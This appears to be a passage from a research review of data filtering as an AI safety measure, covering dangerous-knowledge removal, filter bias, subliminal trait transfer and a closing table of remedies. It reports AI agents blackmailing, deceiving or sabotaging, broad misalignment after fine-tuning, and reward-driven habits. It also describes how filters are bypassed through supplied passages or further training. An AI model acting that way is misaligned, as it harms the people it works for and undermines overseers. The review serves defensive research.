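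Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage about as well as the ordinary model could. This limits how much filtering protects an assistant with web search, which can find pages that its developer removed from the training data. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, helped when the prompt included such a passage. No combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

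Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless test case. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better in larger models, and the largest filtered models performed on medical text as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The researchers could still train these models to respond appropriately to medical questions, so a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn how to behave when it comes up.

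Filtering works for biology but had worked poorly for toxicity and harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant needs no precise knowledge and can come from almost any text. Their explanation fits most of the evidence, including the earlier finding that the villain persona in GPT-4o responds to war reporting and fan fiction.

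Filtering can still shift a model's tendencies. Longpre and colleagues made base models less toxic by filtering their training data, and removing text about AI changed how often a model chose the bad option in AI dilemmas. But developers can't rely on filtering to remove a tendency, especially once someone changes the prompt or trains the model further.

### What filters delete by mistake

Filtering also removes harmless text, and it removes more of the text about some groups than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four common filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. One filter, a list of sexual words used in making C4, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people described as cisgender (not transgender). It flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning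 Central Americans, while two filters based on classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. A gap this large suggests that the list flagged sentences for containing particular words, regardless of their meaning in context.

These percentages are based only on sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure the share of all such sentences that a developer would lose. They do show that the choice of filter has a large effect on whose lives appear in a model's training data.

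Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often the filters err on ordinary text. The students also judged single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from an abusive page. But nearly 3,000 sentences passed all four filters even though a separate safety model flagged them as toxic or demeaning.

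Classifier errors are worst for the rarest and most serious material. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* rechecked 975 documents that its own classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were harmless. The false alarms included chemical safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. A developer who deleted everything in that category would lose about 36 other documents for each severely harmful one. Mislabelling a document does less damage than deleting it, because a model can still learn chemistry from a data sheet that carries the wrong label.

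### Traits that leave no words to filter

Filters look for harmful content, so they can't catch a trait that passes through text containing none. This happens in subliminal learning, which made a model prefer owls in the experiment mentioned earlier. In the set-up that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often picks up the preference.

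The student has to be closely related to the teacher, normally a copy of the same original model. One explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. A student with nearly the same weights can most easily imitate that pattern by changing in the same way, which makes it favour cats too. Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Live Science, June 2026) reported a more alarming version, in which models picked up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence.

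OpenAI could find the training examples that mentioned goblins by searching for the word, but developers have no such word to search for when a preference is hidden in number sequences. This matters because companies often train new models on text written by their older ones.

However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights, and it produced the rank-1 adapter that turned a model into a villain. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can have. With Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

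The effect also depended on the system prompt. The unmodified model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with none.

Pretraining changes all the weights, so these results give little reason to fear subliminal learning there. They also suggest that a test under the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that appears under the usual one. But Nief and colleagues worked with small open models, while Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. A sensible precaution is to have an unrelated model write the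 training text, and to test the finished model's behaviour as well as inspect its data.

### What developers say they do

Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models from 2018 to 2022. All of them used some kind of quality filter, but only four used a toxicity filter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes the usual practice as using simple rules to remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from certain addresses or with explicit profanity.

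Companies now talk more about filtering, but they disclose few details. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited documents in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used or how they checked the results.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a recent example. The model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and they plan to detect individual harms more specifically. The one-paragraph description of this filtering gives no quantities and doesn't mention insults, extremist writing or stories about AI. The developers relied on post-training to shape the model's conduct. They trained a separate copy of the model on safety data, then had the final model learn from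 both that copy and a more capable one.

Open projects are easier to check. Olmo 3's developers published the filtering steps described earlier, which remove spam and adult sites but don't test for hostility. The data is also public, so the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* team could run their own classifier over it, which rated 4.7% of the documents as harmful. That is probably an overestimate, because most of the flagged documents scored lower on a second check. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a report card showing how its safety scores are distributed and how often harmful phrases occur. A company could publish this without releasing the text itself.

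### Matching the measure to the behaviour

What developers should filter out, keep or add depends on the behaviour, and for several behaviours the best evidence is about post-training data rather than web text. Most of these experiments used small models, so developers should test any change to the data on their own post-trained models before relying on it.

| Behaviour | Data measure with the best evidence | Evidence and its main weakness |
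|---|---|---|
| Insults and slurs in a base model's ordinary output | Label toxic text during pretraining | Korbak and colleagues cut average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, but in a very small model and with the same classifier as judge |
| Abuse that survives post-training | Keep some toxic text, then train on better and worse answers | Li and colleagues measured toxicity of 13.0 with 4chan text and 29.7 without, but the two models had different amounts of training text |
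| Help with harmful requests after later fine-tuning | Add rewritten pages, refusals and moral explanations | Maini and colleagues cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, but did not test each addition alone |
| Use of dangerous specialist knowledge | Delete the relevant text | O'Brien and colleagues found that the gap lasted through 10,000 steps of retraining, but not when the prompt supplied the facts |
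| Blackmail, deception or sabotage by an AI agent | Add documents and conversations that show good conduct and the reasons for it | Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents, but OpenAI found little effect on agent tasks when it added similar documents to a larger model |
| Broad hostility after narrow fine-tuning | Remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data, and retrain on good ones | OpenAI researchers cut misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1% with 120 good examples, though some of this may be suppression |
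| One bad reply leading to worse ones | Add examples that start badly and recover | Qi and colleagues made refusals harder to break this way, but nobody has tested it on a case like Sydney |
| Odd habits, such as mentioning goblins | Correct the reward and filter the reused examples | OpenAI traced the habit to a reward, but did not report retraining the same model without it |
| Traits inherited from another model's text | Have an unrelated model write the text | Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on related models, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile even then |
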